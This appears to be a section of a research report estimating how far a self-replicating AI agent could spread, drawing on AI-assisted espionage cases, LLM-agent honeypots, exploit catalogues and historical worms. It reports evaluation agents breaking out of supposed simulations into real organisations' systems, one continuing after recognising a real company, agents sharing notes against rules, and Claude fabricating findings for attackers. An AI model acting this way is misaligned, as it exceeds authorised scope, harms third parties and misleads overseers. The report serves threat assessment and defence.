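The trial is also rare evidence of how common flaws are on a network that wasn't set up for testing. Together the professionals found 49 distinct, valid flaws. If each was on a different host, about one host in 160 had a flaw that a skilled person could find in a short engagement. The share of hosts that would suit a replicating agent must be smaller, because some flaws gave little control over the machine and many machines probably had no suitable GPU. The scoring system also rewarded difficult attacks, whereas an agent trying to spread would do better to look for easy ones.

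The trial has little value as a test of defences. The university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Participants had about ten hours, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably find more.

### Attacks that people launched

Staff get no advance warning of a real attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

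Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It explored networks, found and exploited flaws, tested stolen login details and sorted through the data it took. People chose the targets and approved the move from exploring to attacking, the use of stolen login details and the final choice of which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

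The 80–90% is a share of effort. The attacks would not necessarily have got that far without people, because the operators spent their few minutes at the points where a mistake would have mattered most. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent replicating by itself would have nobody to check its work, although models have improved a good deal since then.

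If a handful means between three and six, the group got into 10–20% of its targets, but this rate is hard to apply to autonomous replication. The operators picked those organisations for their intelligence value and were prepared to spend days on each. Such organisations probably have better defences than most, which would lower the rate, while sustained attention from a well-funded group would raise it. An intrusion also counted as a success if it gave access to useful information, even if the group found no machine that could run a large model.

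Anthropic's records are good evidence of what Claude did, since the requests went through Anthropic's systems. They are weaker evidence of what happened inside the victims' networks, and they contain nothing about any other model the group may have used. The case is known because Anthropic noticed it. A group that used an open model on its own hardware would not have appeared in any developer's records.

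A less dramatic case from 2026 provides something close to a count of failures. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the files of a Chinese-speaking attacker who had given an agent based on a DeepSeek model a general task and let it choose its own targets. Unit 42 found no sign that the attacker had steered the session beyond that first instruction.

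The agent began with a known flaw in a program for building AI applications. It listed 84 servers running the program, and its scan found one with a vulnerable version. The attack failed because it needed a setting that the owner had not enabled. The agent then gave up on that program, compared how many installations ten types of software had, and chose a workflow tool with 25,209 listed installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these and probed roughly 40. Most did not respond. Three had vulnerable versions, but the attack needed a page that was open without a login, which none of them had. The agent scanned more than 50 other servers and found none it could use.

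Planting a flaw in a test environment guarantees a target that a real network may not contain. Three of about 40 servers, or 7.5%, ran software with a catalogued flaw, yet none was open to the attack. An estimate based on software versions alone would have overstated the number of suitable targets. In the University of Toronto's worm experiment, by contrast, the researchers had checked that every machine had a working way in.

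Unit 42 nevertheless describes the agent's failure as narrow, because servers with weaker settings would have been compromised. How narrow it was depends on how many such servers exist. If the sample was random and the agent attacked competently, no successes among about 90 servers is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 25 open servers among the 25,209 on the agent's list. The agent stopped after a sample of about 100, which Unit 42 thinks was probably to save computing power, and it might have got into a server if it had tried more of them.

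The same attacker was more successful by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers. The manual attacks exploited different flaws in different software, so this does not show that people are better at hacking than agents. The attacker's own success rate cannot be calculated either, because the attacker had deleted the list of hosts used for one batch of attacks.

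Unit 42 has these details only because the agent accidentally exposed its operator's files to the internet. More careful attackers, or attackers with better agents, are less likely to leave such a complete record, so the published cases probably overrepresent clumsy attacks.

### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy that looks like a vulnerable computer and records whoever attacks it. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) used honeypots to estimate how many attackers are AI agents. Their decoys accepted remote logins at ten internet addresses in several countries and contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore. Since a person could follow the instructions too, the researchers also measured response times. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than anyone could read and type.

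The decoys in Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential AI agents in about three months. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, three of which had also passed the timing test. The 14 detections came from only seven internet addresses, so they may represent fewer than 14 separate attackers.

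Fourteen in 16.6 million is less than one per million, but this is a share of interactions, not of attackers. An ordinary attack program can make a huge number of attempts. The busiest address on the dashboard made 156,368, while no address associated with a potential agent had more than four detections. If the researchers had counted attackers, agents would have made up a larger but probably still small share.

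The method has also become less effective, because detection requires an agent to obey a stranger's instruction and developers have been training models not to. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) write in *Say Shibboleth* that prompt-based traps face increasingly capable defences. They also cite an agent that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues for spotting them, and in 19% without the clues. An agent that recognises a decoy and leaves is not counted. The timing test may also miss a model that reasons at length before it acts, because such a model could respond as slowly as a person.

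Reworr and Volkov's numbers are therefore best treated as a minimum for one kind of target between 2024 and 2025. They show that somebody had probably pointed agents at random servers by then, but not how many of those agents would have succeeded elsewhere, because a honeypot lets attackers in by design. Reworr and Volkov also point out that their ten addresses cover a tiny part of the internet, and that attackers with more ambitious targets would have no reason to visit those addresses.

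### Test runs that reached real organisations

The most informative cases of 2026 were accidents. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to the evaluation.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, gives a fuller list of what the agents reached. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI had already reported in July that the agents used publicly exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*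 (2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July, and that the agents reached data including five customer datasets and a database. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any software it shipped.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident that the first search had missed.

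| Model | Runs | What it reached | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Third parties' systems | Anthropic found it months later |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data | The model continued after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that ran its code and, through one of them, a security company's database | A public software registry removed the code after about an hour |
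| Internal research model | 1 | One company's internet-facing application | The model stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

All four prompts described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic at first thought the models had believed this, but has since concluded that they were biased towards believing it.

These incidents show that agents can get into systems that nobody prepared for them, without a person choosing each step. Claude did so with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. Researchers plant the same kinds of flaws in test networks, which weakens the objection that planted flaws are unlike real ones. It is still unknown how many real machines have such flaws.

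The attack on Hugging Face goes further, because the agents also found and used flaws that nobody had catalogued. OpenAI mentions the AI Security Institute's cyber range results for GPT-5.6 Sol and concludes that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". That conclusion is reasonable for OpenAI's models in general, but the range results and the incident mostly involve different models. According to the August account, an internal research model drove the main intrusion, while GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data.

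The benchmark the agents were taking would have been a poor guide to their ability to break into real systems. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks before the incident. When the agents shared notes during the intrusion, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198, so agents that were stuck on the benchmark still broke into a real company. Each task allowed only one piece of software as a target, while the internet offered many. The incident is therefore a real case of the weakness in rule-out inference described earlier.

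The agents also had more time and more contact with other agents than most tests allow. Anthropic's runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, while the attacker in the simulated networks with AI defenders had only one hour. OpenAI's agents used very large amounts of reasoning and shared what they learned, although each was supposed to work alone. An evaluation that runs one agent for an hour could record a failure where agents with more time and shared findings might succeed.

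These incidents do not give a success rate. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but most of those runs did not involve an attempt on a real system. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no more cases of similar severity. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, which is nearly 3,000 times lower only because Anthropic searched more transcripts. Calculating a success rate would require the number of runs in which a model tried to enter a real organisation's system, including failed attempts, and neither company has published that number.

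In the run that comes closest, Anthropic's internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. That is three times the 3,000 or so hosts per success in the earlier invented example, and it is the only published figure of its kind among these incidents. But it comes from a single run, which Anthropic selected because it succeeded. Runs that scanned thousands of hosts without breaking in would not count as incidents, so the true success rate could be much lower than one in 9,000. It could also be higher, because scanning a host is not the same as seriously trying to break into it, and the model stopped of its own accord. The company's application also may not have been on a machine that could run a copy of the model.

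The incidents give mixed evidence about how well defenders detect and stop intrusions. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report, the two that Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing, and one of the incidents dated back to April or earlier. Test networks with no monitoring may therefore resemble some real companies more closely than critics suppose. Even Hugging Face took time to stop the intrusion. OpenAI dates the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to 11 July, and the recovered actions continue until 13 July. If a server there had suitable hardware and the agents had tried to copy a model onto it, two days would probably have been enough.

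Mythos 5's run also tested getting money, which RepliBench covers only with simulated services. The model needed an account to publish its code, and it tried several ways to get money for a phone number so that it could register the account. All of them failed, and it eventually found a free way to register. One failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that getting money from strangers was harder for this model than breaking into their systems. That difficulty matters for an agent that would have to rent its computers.

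All these models ran without the safeguards that their developers add before release. Anthropic says its released safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The incidents are therefore most relevant to models without such safeguards, including open-weight models whose users have removed them. The affected organisations were also not a random sample of the internet. Opus 4.7 attacked one because it had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise, and OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers.

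On 4 August, the AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) briefly describes. Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which it had deliberately been given internet access.

### Whether an agent has spread in the wild

None of these accounts describes an agent that set up a working copy of its own model on a victim's computer, let alone a copy that then replicated further. Anthropic says Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the three incidents the company reported in July. The code that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems because other people's software downloaded it from a public registry. The code did not contain the model or copy itself to other systems.

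Guan and colleagues built the nearest thing to a self-sustaining AI worm. They wrote in 2026 that nobody had previously demonstrated the combination of attacks devised on the spot, self-replication and stolen computing power. They kept the worm inside an isolated virtual network, so it is not a case of spread in the wild.

In every attack described here where the model is known, it ran on computers that its developer controlled. The espionage group used Claude through Anthropic, the attacker Unit 42 studied used DeepSeek's own service, and the July incidents involved models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic. This made the agents much easier to stop than a replicator would be. Anthropic banned the espionage group's accounts, and OpenAI shut down its evaluation runs. The real incidents are therefore evidence only about finding targets, breaking in and moving around networks. Laboratory experiments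 are still the only evidence about moving the weights to a stranger's machine and running them there.

The lack of reports is stronger evidence against a large outbreak than a small one. Thousands of copies scanning for new machines would run into many organisations' defences, and somebody would probably recognise them. A handful of copies on badly monitored GPU servers could easily escape notice. An agent using an open model on stolen hardware would leave no trace in a developer's records, the hardware's owners might be no more alert than the two companies that failed to notice Claude, and the agent would have little reason to visit a decoy without a GPU.

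Better detection could narrow this gap. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that require a visitor to write something, such as a record of a proposed change, before granting its request. Using the writing and any model name the agent gave, they picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. In a separate experiment, they identified the harness in 92% of runs. They tested the method on agents they ran themselves, so it may be less accurate against real attackers. If it works on real attackers, defenders could track one combination of model and harness across attacks. Seeing the same combination on a growing number of hijacked machines would be an early sign of replication, though many separate attackers using the same popular tool could produce much the same pattern.

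## Records of exploitation and models of exploit likelihood

An agent that breaks into strangers' machines needs flaws that those machines have. The live incidents show that machines with usable flaws exist, but they are too few to show how common such machines are. Security agencies and companies keep much larger records of which flaws attackers use and how quickly owners repair them. Evaluators can use these records to check whether the flaws in a replication test resemble the ones attackers go after. The records are much less useful for estimating what share of hosts an agent could enter, because most count flaws or break-ins rather than machines.

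### The KEV catalogue

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA created it for the US government, whose agencies must fix each listed flaw by a deadline, usually within two weeks. CISA encourages everyone else to do the same.

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for adding a flaw to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. The flaw must have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation "in the wild", and a clear remedy, such as an update from the software's maker. Scanning for a flaw or publishing attack code does not count as exploitation, but an attempted attack does, even if the target is a honeypot or an already patched server. A KEV entry therefore shows that somebody tried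 to exploit the flaw, but not that the attempt worked.

CISA does not consider how easy a flaw is to exploit when deciding whether to add it to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. Its definition of exploitability includes "wormability", meaning whether an attack can spread from one machine to another without any user action. Some flaws in the catalog would be very useful to a replicating agent and others would be almost useless, and the entry criteria do not distinguish between them.

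CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* is short. In *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper from the US standards agency NIST, Mell and Spring (2025) counted 1,228 entries in December 2024, about 0.5% of the 260,000 CVEs that existed then. The catalog later grew to 1,371 entries.

CISA lists flaws that matter to the US government or to critical infrastructure, so its catalogue is biased towards those flaws and may never include one in a hobbyist's media server, however often attackers use it. Flaws usually stay on the list permanently, so an entry is not evidence of how often anyone attacks the flaw today. The list also depends on what CISA and its suppliers can observe. SC Media's *CISA details known exploited vulnerabilities considerations* reports that the agency buys threat intelligence that includes honeypot detections and sightings of malware. SecurityWeek found no public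 reports of attacks for some entries. CISA told the outlet that attackers had used every listed flaw, but outsiders cannot check this.

### How attackers get in and how quickly owners patch

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on almost a hundred contributors and covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches up to autumn 2025. In 31% of the breaches with a known way in, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw, and in 13% they abused login details. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this is the first of the report's 19 editions in which stolen login details were not the most common way in.

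Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the security company's investigations during 2025, and its figures are similar. In cases where investigators could identify how attackers got in, exploits were the most common route at 32%, followed by voice phishing (tricking people over the phone) at 11%. Stolen login details accounted for 9%. Mandiant's "exploit" category includes only flaws with a CVE identifier.

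These percentages are shares of successful break-ins. Neither report counts failed attempts, so the percentages don't measure the chance that an attack works. Ten break-ins from a million attempts to exploit a flaw would count the same as ten from twenty attempts.

The flaws Mandiant saw most often in 2025 were in three business systems: SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint. All three were zero-days, meaning that attackers exploited them before a patch existed. Google's analysts think at least four groups exploited the SAP flaw before its patch came out in April 2025, and they tracked six more groups afterwards. The later groups could use the flaw only on unpatched machines.

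Attackers now often exploit flaws before a patch is available. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, or seven days before the patch's release. A few very early attacks can make the mean negative even if most attacks come after the patch. For example, if attackers exploited one flaw 60 days before its patch and three others 5, 10 and 17 days after theirs, the mean would be minus seven days.

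Verizon measured the speed of patching using records from the security company Qualys on flaws in the KEV catalogue. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to fix than the year before, which may explain much of the delay.

The 7-day and 43-day figures cannot be added to give a 50-day window for attackers, because they describe different sets of flaws, and one is a mean and the other a median.

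The share of machines still open is more useful for estimating spread. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports on more than a billion Qualys records. Four weeks after CISA added a flaw to the catalogue, 35% of affected instances were still open, up from 27% in the previous year's data, and about 9% stayed open for a long time. The 65% fixed by then looks better than the 26% fully fixed in Verizon's summary, probably because a flaw counts as fully fixed only when an organisation has repaired every affected machine. A replicating agent needs only one unrepaired machine. The shares still open are probably higher across the internet as a whole, because Qualys's records come from organisations that track their flaws.

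Mell and Spring cite a finding that 66% of exploits are for flaws at least five years old and 37% are for flaws at least ten years old. Old flaws therefore do not by themselves make a test network unrealistic.

### How EPSS scores a flaw

The KEV catalogue records vulnerabilities that have already been exploited. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead gives every CVE a daily score that estimates the chance of exploitation activity in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the scores, and Mell and Spring found that 111 security products used them in January 2025.

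EPSS is a machine-learning model with several thousand inputs that describe a flaw. Two examples in FIRST's documentation are whether an attacker can exploit the flaw remotely and whether it lets the attacker run code. The model is trained to predict attacks detected by sensors that a small number of security-monitoring companies use to watch their customers' networks. It learns which kinds of flaw tended to draw those attacks, then applies the same patterns to every CVE, including those that nobody has attacked yet.

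The developers of EPSS deliberately left past attacks on a flaw out of the model's inputs. When they tried including them, the model gave them too much weight and became worse at spotting flaws that attackers would turn to next. An attack last month therefore doesn't raise a flaw's score this month. For this reason, FIRST says that EPSS "works best just below the obvious" and advises people to ignore the score once they have evidence of exploitation.

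The meaning of the score also depends on the sensors. FIRST defines exploitation activity as evidence that someone tried to exploit a flaw, whether or not the target was vulnerable. A score of 0.10 should mean that sensors will detect an attempt against about one in ten flaws with that score. With different sensors, the right score for the same flaw could be higher or lower.

Version 3 of the model, from March 2023, was much more accurate than the first two. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) announced the next version in March 2025, after version 3 had become slightly less accurate over two years. A model like this needs updating as attackers change their habits, and it can lose accuracy even without a dramatic change.

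Jacobs reports evidence of exploitation activity against around 12,000 flaws every month, nearly nine times the 1,371 entries in the KEV catalogue. The catalogue also counts failed attempts, so the difference must come mainly from the catalogue's narrower scope and from what each group can see. Any estimate of the share of flaws that attackers use therefore depends partly on the sensors that collected the data.

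### Coverage and efficiency

Organisations cannot fix everything at once, so they often choose a threshold and give priority to flaws that score above it. The developers of EPSS judge such a choice by two measures:

Coverage = flaws above the threshold that attackers went on to use ÷ all flaws that attackers went on to use

Efficiency = flaws above the threshold that attackers went on to use ÷ all flaws above the threshold

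Statisticians call these recall and precision. A third measure, effort, is the share of all flaws that are above the threshold.

Suppose sensors will detect attacks on 40 of 1,000 flaws in the next 30 days. (The numbers are invented, though 4% is close to the real share implied by Jacobs's 12,000.) A high threshold selects 50 flaws, including 30 of the 40 that will be attacked, while a low threshold selects 200, including 38.

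| Threshold | Flaws selected | Of these, attacked | Coverage | Efficiency | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 30 | 30/40 = 75% | 30/50 = 60% | 5% |
| Low | 200 | 38 | 38/40 = 95% | 38/200 = 19% | 20% |

Both thresholds do much better than choosing flaws at random, which would give an efficiency of about 4%. The low threshold finds eight more of the attacked flaws but requires four times as much work.

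Empirical Security's *EPSS: Effort vs Coverage* tested the model's scores from 1 February 2025 against the flaws attackers used over the next 30 days. This is a proper test of predictive validity because the scores existed before the outcomes. No comparable check against later outcomes exists for replication tests.

The test is still a limited guide to spread, because coverage counts every flaw equally. In the example, the ten attacked flaws that the high threshold missed might all be in obscure programs with a few hundred users, or one of them might be in software on a million servers. Coverage would be 75% in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal for predicting how far an agent could spread.

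### NIST's estimate of past exploitation

Mell and Spring wanted to know how many flaws the KEV catalogue misses. Their measure, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), uses a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the chance that somebody has already observed an attack on it. Spring works at CISA, which runs the catalogue.

They divide the time since the flaw's first score into 30-day windows and take the score at the start of each one. If the scores are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

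LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that sensors detected no attack in that window. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that they detected none in any window, and subtracting the result from one gives the chance that they detected at least one. If the last window is shorter than 30 days, its score shrinks in proportion to its length.

Small monthly chances add up, so a flaw that scores 0.05 in 12 windows in a row has an LEV of 1 − 0.95¹², or 0.46. Mell and Spring give a real example, CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in an add-on for the website software WordPress. Its score never exceeded 0.16 in 20 windows, but its LEV was 0.70.

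The formula has a "greater than or equal to" sign because EPSS ignores past attacks. Attackers are more likely to use a flaw again once they have used it, so the flaw's later EPSS scores are too low. The result is a lower bound only if the scores are otherwise accurate. If they were consistently twice as high as they should be, the 12-window example would give 46% instead of 26%. Mell and Spring list this kind of calibration error as a possible problem. They also say that LEV's margin of error is still unknown, because checking it would require non-public data on when attackers first used each flaw.

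The sum of the LEV values for a group of flaws estimates how many of them attackers have already used. For the 66,125 flaws published after version 3 of EPSS appeared, the sum was 1,006, or 1.5%. For all 273,979 flaws with a score, it was 39,925, or 14.6%, though the older scores are less accurate. Several hundred flaws had an LEV close to 1, and many of them were not on the lists of exploited flaws that Mell and Spring checked.

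LEV is much worse at identifying individual flaws. Even a list of every flaw with an LEV above 0.1 included no more than 60% of the KEV catalogue. Most flaws have a very low LEV, but there are so many of them that attackers will still use a fair number, and LEV cannot be used to identify which ones. Mell and Spring therefore recommend using LEV to supplement lists of known exploited flaws rather than replace them.

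Because recall is low, a replication test that included only flaws with high scores would leave out many that attackers have used.

### What the records leave out

| Record | What it counts | Main gap for predicting spread |
|---|---|---|
| KEV catalogue | Flaws that somebody has at least tried to exploit | How many attempts there were and how many worked |
| EPSS | The chance that sensors will see an attempt on a flaw within 30 days | How many hosts have the flaw |
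| LEV | The chance that somebody has already seen an attempt on a flaw | The same, and its accuracy is unknown |
| Verizon and Mandiant | Successful break-ins | Attempts that failed |
| Qualys's patching records | Catalogued flaws that owners have not fixed | Owners who do not track their flaws |

The first three records cover attempts but not whether they succeeded, and Verizon and Mandiant cover only successes. Dividing the successes by the attempts would not give a success rate, because the two groups of records cover different victims, periods and flaws.

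The KEV catalogue, EPSS and LEV also cover only flaws with a CVE identifier, which default passwords and databases left open to the internet don't have. These weaknesses matter for agents in particular. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, Claude got into real companies through weak passwords and services that required no login.

Weaknesses of this kind may also last longer than catalogued flaws. Verizon found that outside suppliers took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions in their cloud accounts. Qualys's customers closed 65% of KEV instances within four weeks. The comparison is rough because the two groups of organisations differ, but it suggests that estimates based only on CVEs omit some of the weaknesses that last longest.

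EPSS scores also leave out attacks on networks that no monitoring company watches, and attacks that use new techniques the sensors do not recognise. The companies that supply the data have business customers, so the scores probably reflect attacks on businesses better than attacks on household devices or university servers. Attacks on a research group's GPU machine, which might suit a replicating agent very well, could easily go unrecorded.

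Nearly all of this data also comes from attacks by people or by programs that people wrote. Criminals who want a ransom look for companies that can pay, and spies look for secrets, whereas a replicating agent would look for computing power. SAP and SharePoint servers are worth attacking for the valuable documents they hold, but few of them are likely to have the hardware to run a large model. The most attacked flaws may therefore be the wrong ones for judging replication.

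### Whether AI has changed the pattern

Exploitation became more common in 2025, but there is little evidence that AI caused the increase. Mandiant does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI", and attributes most successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

The number of exploited zero-days was fairly steady. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), at Google, tracked 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. But the security company Rapid7 (2026) reports that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation roughly doubled, from 71 to 146. The two companies use different criteria, but if both are right, most of the growth came from flaws that attackers began exploiting after disclosure. AI could have contributed by making it quicker to turn a published description into a working attack, but better detection or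 more disclosed flaws could produce the same increase.

Verizon examined how attackers used AI and found that the median group had sought AI help with 15 documented techniques. Most of the malware and tools they developed with AI used well-known techniques, and less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware involved techniques with no more than one known example. Up to autumn 2025, attackers therefore seem to have used AI mainly to carry out familiar techniques faster. That would change the speed of attacks more than the choice of flaws, so a model like EPSS would still predict reasonably well what attackers would try.

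The data predate the incidents of July 2026 and the models that solved the AI Security Institute's hardest range. Verizon reports early signs in 2026 of AI helping people find flaws and turn them into weapons, but its breach data end too soon to measure the effect. The EPSS test used even older scores, from February 2025, so it cannot show whether EPSS would predict what current agents would attack.

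Timing is one reason to expect EPSS to do worse if agents carry out more of the attacks. Mell and Spring describe a typical pattern in which a flaw's score starts near zero, rises for some months to a peak and then falls. The score is often lowest just after disclosure, when the fewest owners have installed a patch. The University of Toronto's worm could use public information to attack flaws disclosed only weeks earlier. If many attackers had such an agent, exploitation could begin before the scores had risen. EPSS's developers could retrain the model on the new pattern of attacks, but only after sensors had recorded enough of them.

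The other reason is that agents can find flaws that have no CVE identifier and therefore no EPSS score, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. If attackers moved to such flaws, the model's measured coverage might stay high even though the model would miss them, because coverage includes only flaws with CVE identifiers.

### Planted flaws and attacked flaws

The University of Toronto's test network is the best one to compare with these records, because Guan and colleagues chose many of its flaws to match what attackers use. A diagram of one run shows which weakness let the worm into each of the 27 machines it took over. Roughly half were flaws in particular software, such as Drupalgeddon2 in the website software Drupal and PrintNightmare in Windows. Others were ordinary mistakes, including reused login details, weak permissions and an industrial device that required no login. The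 diagram also includes a flaw in Webmin, a server management tool that has at least one entry in the KEV catalogue.

In one respect, this mixture is more realistic than a test drawn only from the KEV catalogue or from flaws with high EPSS scores. Either kind of test would have left out the passwords and permissions, which attackers and agents use in real break-ins.

The choice of software is less typical, since none of Mandiant's three most exploited systems appears in the diagram. Much of the software that does appear is free and easy to install, which helps researchers who have to build 33 machines and reset them 15 times. The less typical choice may be an advantage for studying replication. Two of the labels refer to flaws in Jupyter and marimo, tools that data scientists use to write and run code, often on machines with GPUs. A flaw in either may be more useful to a replicating agent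 than a flaw in an accounting system, even if criminals attack the accounting system more often.

A test can match the types of flaw that attackers really use and still be badly wrong about how common those flaws are. Suppose, for illustration, that one reachable host in 1,000 runs a program with a flaw in the KEV catalogue. By Qualys's figures, 35% of the affected hosts are still vulnerable four weeks after the flaw enters the catalogue, or about one host in 2,900 overall. Once only the long-lasting 9% remain, it is about one in 11,000. A test network of 33 machines with the flaw planted on just one would overstate how common it is by a factor of nearly 90 at four weeks and more than 300 later on.

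An agent that can use many flaws can reach more hosts. If it could use 20 flaws like this one, each in a different program on different hosts, about one host in 560 would be open to it even at the 9% stage. The Toronto network has many kinds of weakness, so it is more informative than a server with a single flaw. But the researchers would need a count of hosts to estimate a rate of spread from that variety, and none of the records in this section includes one.

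Even the figure of one in 560 would be too high if some of the hosts counted as open could not be exploited. In Unit 42's case, three servers ran vulnerable software but lacked the setting that the attack needed, and they would have been counted as open based on patching records. The figure could also be too low, because other hosts might have weak passwords or uncatalogued flaws that the calculation ignores.

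### Why an EPSS score is not a success rate

An EPSS score should not be put directly into the earlier formula for the chance of a new copy, because it is the probability that a flaw will be exploited anywhere in the world, while the formula needs the probability of an event on one host.

Suppose a flaw exists on 100,000 hosts. In one month, attackers try it on 500 of them and get into 100, and sensors detect some of the attempts. In another month, they try it on all 100,000 and get into 20,000.

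| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors saw exploitation activity | Yes | Yes |
| Share of vulnerable hosts that attackers entered | 0.1% | 20% |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 20% | 20% |

EPSS forecasts only the first row. A perfect forecast would be 100% in both months, even though a vulnerable host was 200 times as likely to be broken into in the second month. A host without the flaw could not be broken into through it in either month, whatever the flaw's score.

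The score is also a poor estimate of an agent's skill. It can be high because a flaw is easy to exploit, because the affected software is popular, or because one criminal group keeps scanning for the flaw. A low score may only mean that attackers have better options. On hosts that have the flaws, an agent might succeed nine times out of ten against one that scores 0.01 and fail every time against one that scores 0.90.

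Agents may also choose targets differently from the attackers in these records. The agent in Unit 42's case chose its second target by the number of installations, which EPSS does not estimate and which is the most important input for forecasting spread.

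## What past computer worms show about spread

Computer worms provide some evidence of how fast an attack moves from one machine to the next. Exploitation records, which count flaws and break-ins, do not show this. Researchers have tracked several worms from the first few machines to hundreds of thousands, and each outbreak depended on much more than a working exploit.

### Two versions of Code Red

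Code Red attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown measured its spread by recording connections to unused internet addresses. A worm that picks targets at random will constantly contact such addresses, which ordinary users have no reason to do.

The first version appeared on 12 July. Each copy generated a list of random addresses to attack, but the random number generator always started from the same value, so every copy produced the same list. New copies kept attacking machines that were already infected or could not be infected, so the worm spread slowly. A second version, which appeared on 19 July, differed only in that each copy started the generator from a different value. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

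Both versions used the same exploit, so they would have scored the same in a test on one prepared server. They differed only in how they found targets, which replication tests don't measure when the prompt names the server.

Code Red exploited a flaw in web server software, but few of its victims were professionally run web servers. During the second wave in August, home broadband and dial-up connections made up 21% of the infected machines, and identifiable web servers only 0.5%. The number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the machines were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. A test designer in 2001 who wanted a realistic target for Code Red would probably have built a professionally run web server.

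### Four outbreaks compared

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues describe its course in *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) and give its doubling time in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). Mirai tried common default passwords on cameras, routers and other household devices. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracks it over seven months. WannaCry spread between Windows computers in May 2017 and locked their files for ransom. The main official review, *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, covers only the health service in England in detail.

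| Worm | Hosts infected | Early doubling time | Vulnerable population | What ended growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, second version | 359,000 in under 14 hours | 37 minutes | About 360,000, inferred from the infections | Few targets left, then a built-in stop at midnight |
| Slammer | At least 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | Uncertain; over 90% infected within 10 minutes | Overloaded networks, then few targets left |
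| Mirai | 64,500 in 20 hours; 600,000 at its peak | 75 minutes | Unknown, and it grew as new versions appeared | Levelled off at 200,000–300,000; later shrank after repairs and probably action by network operators |
| WannaCry | More than 200,000 | Not reported | Not reported | A researcher activated a kill switch on the first evening |

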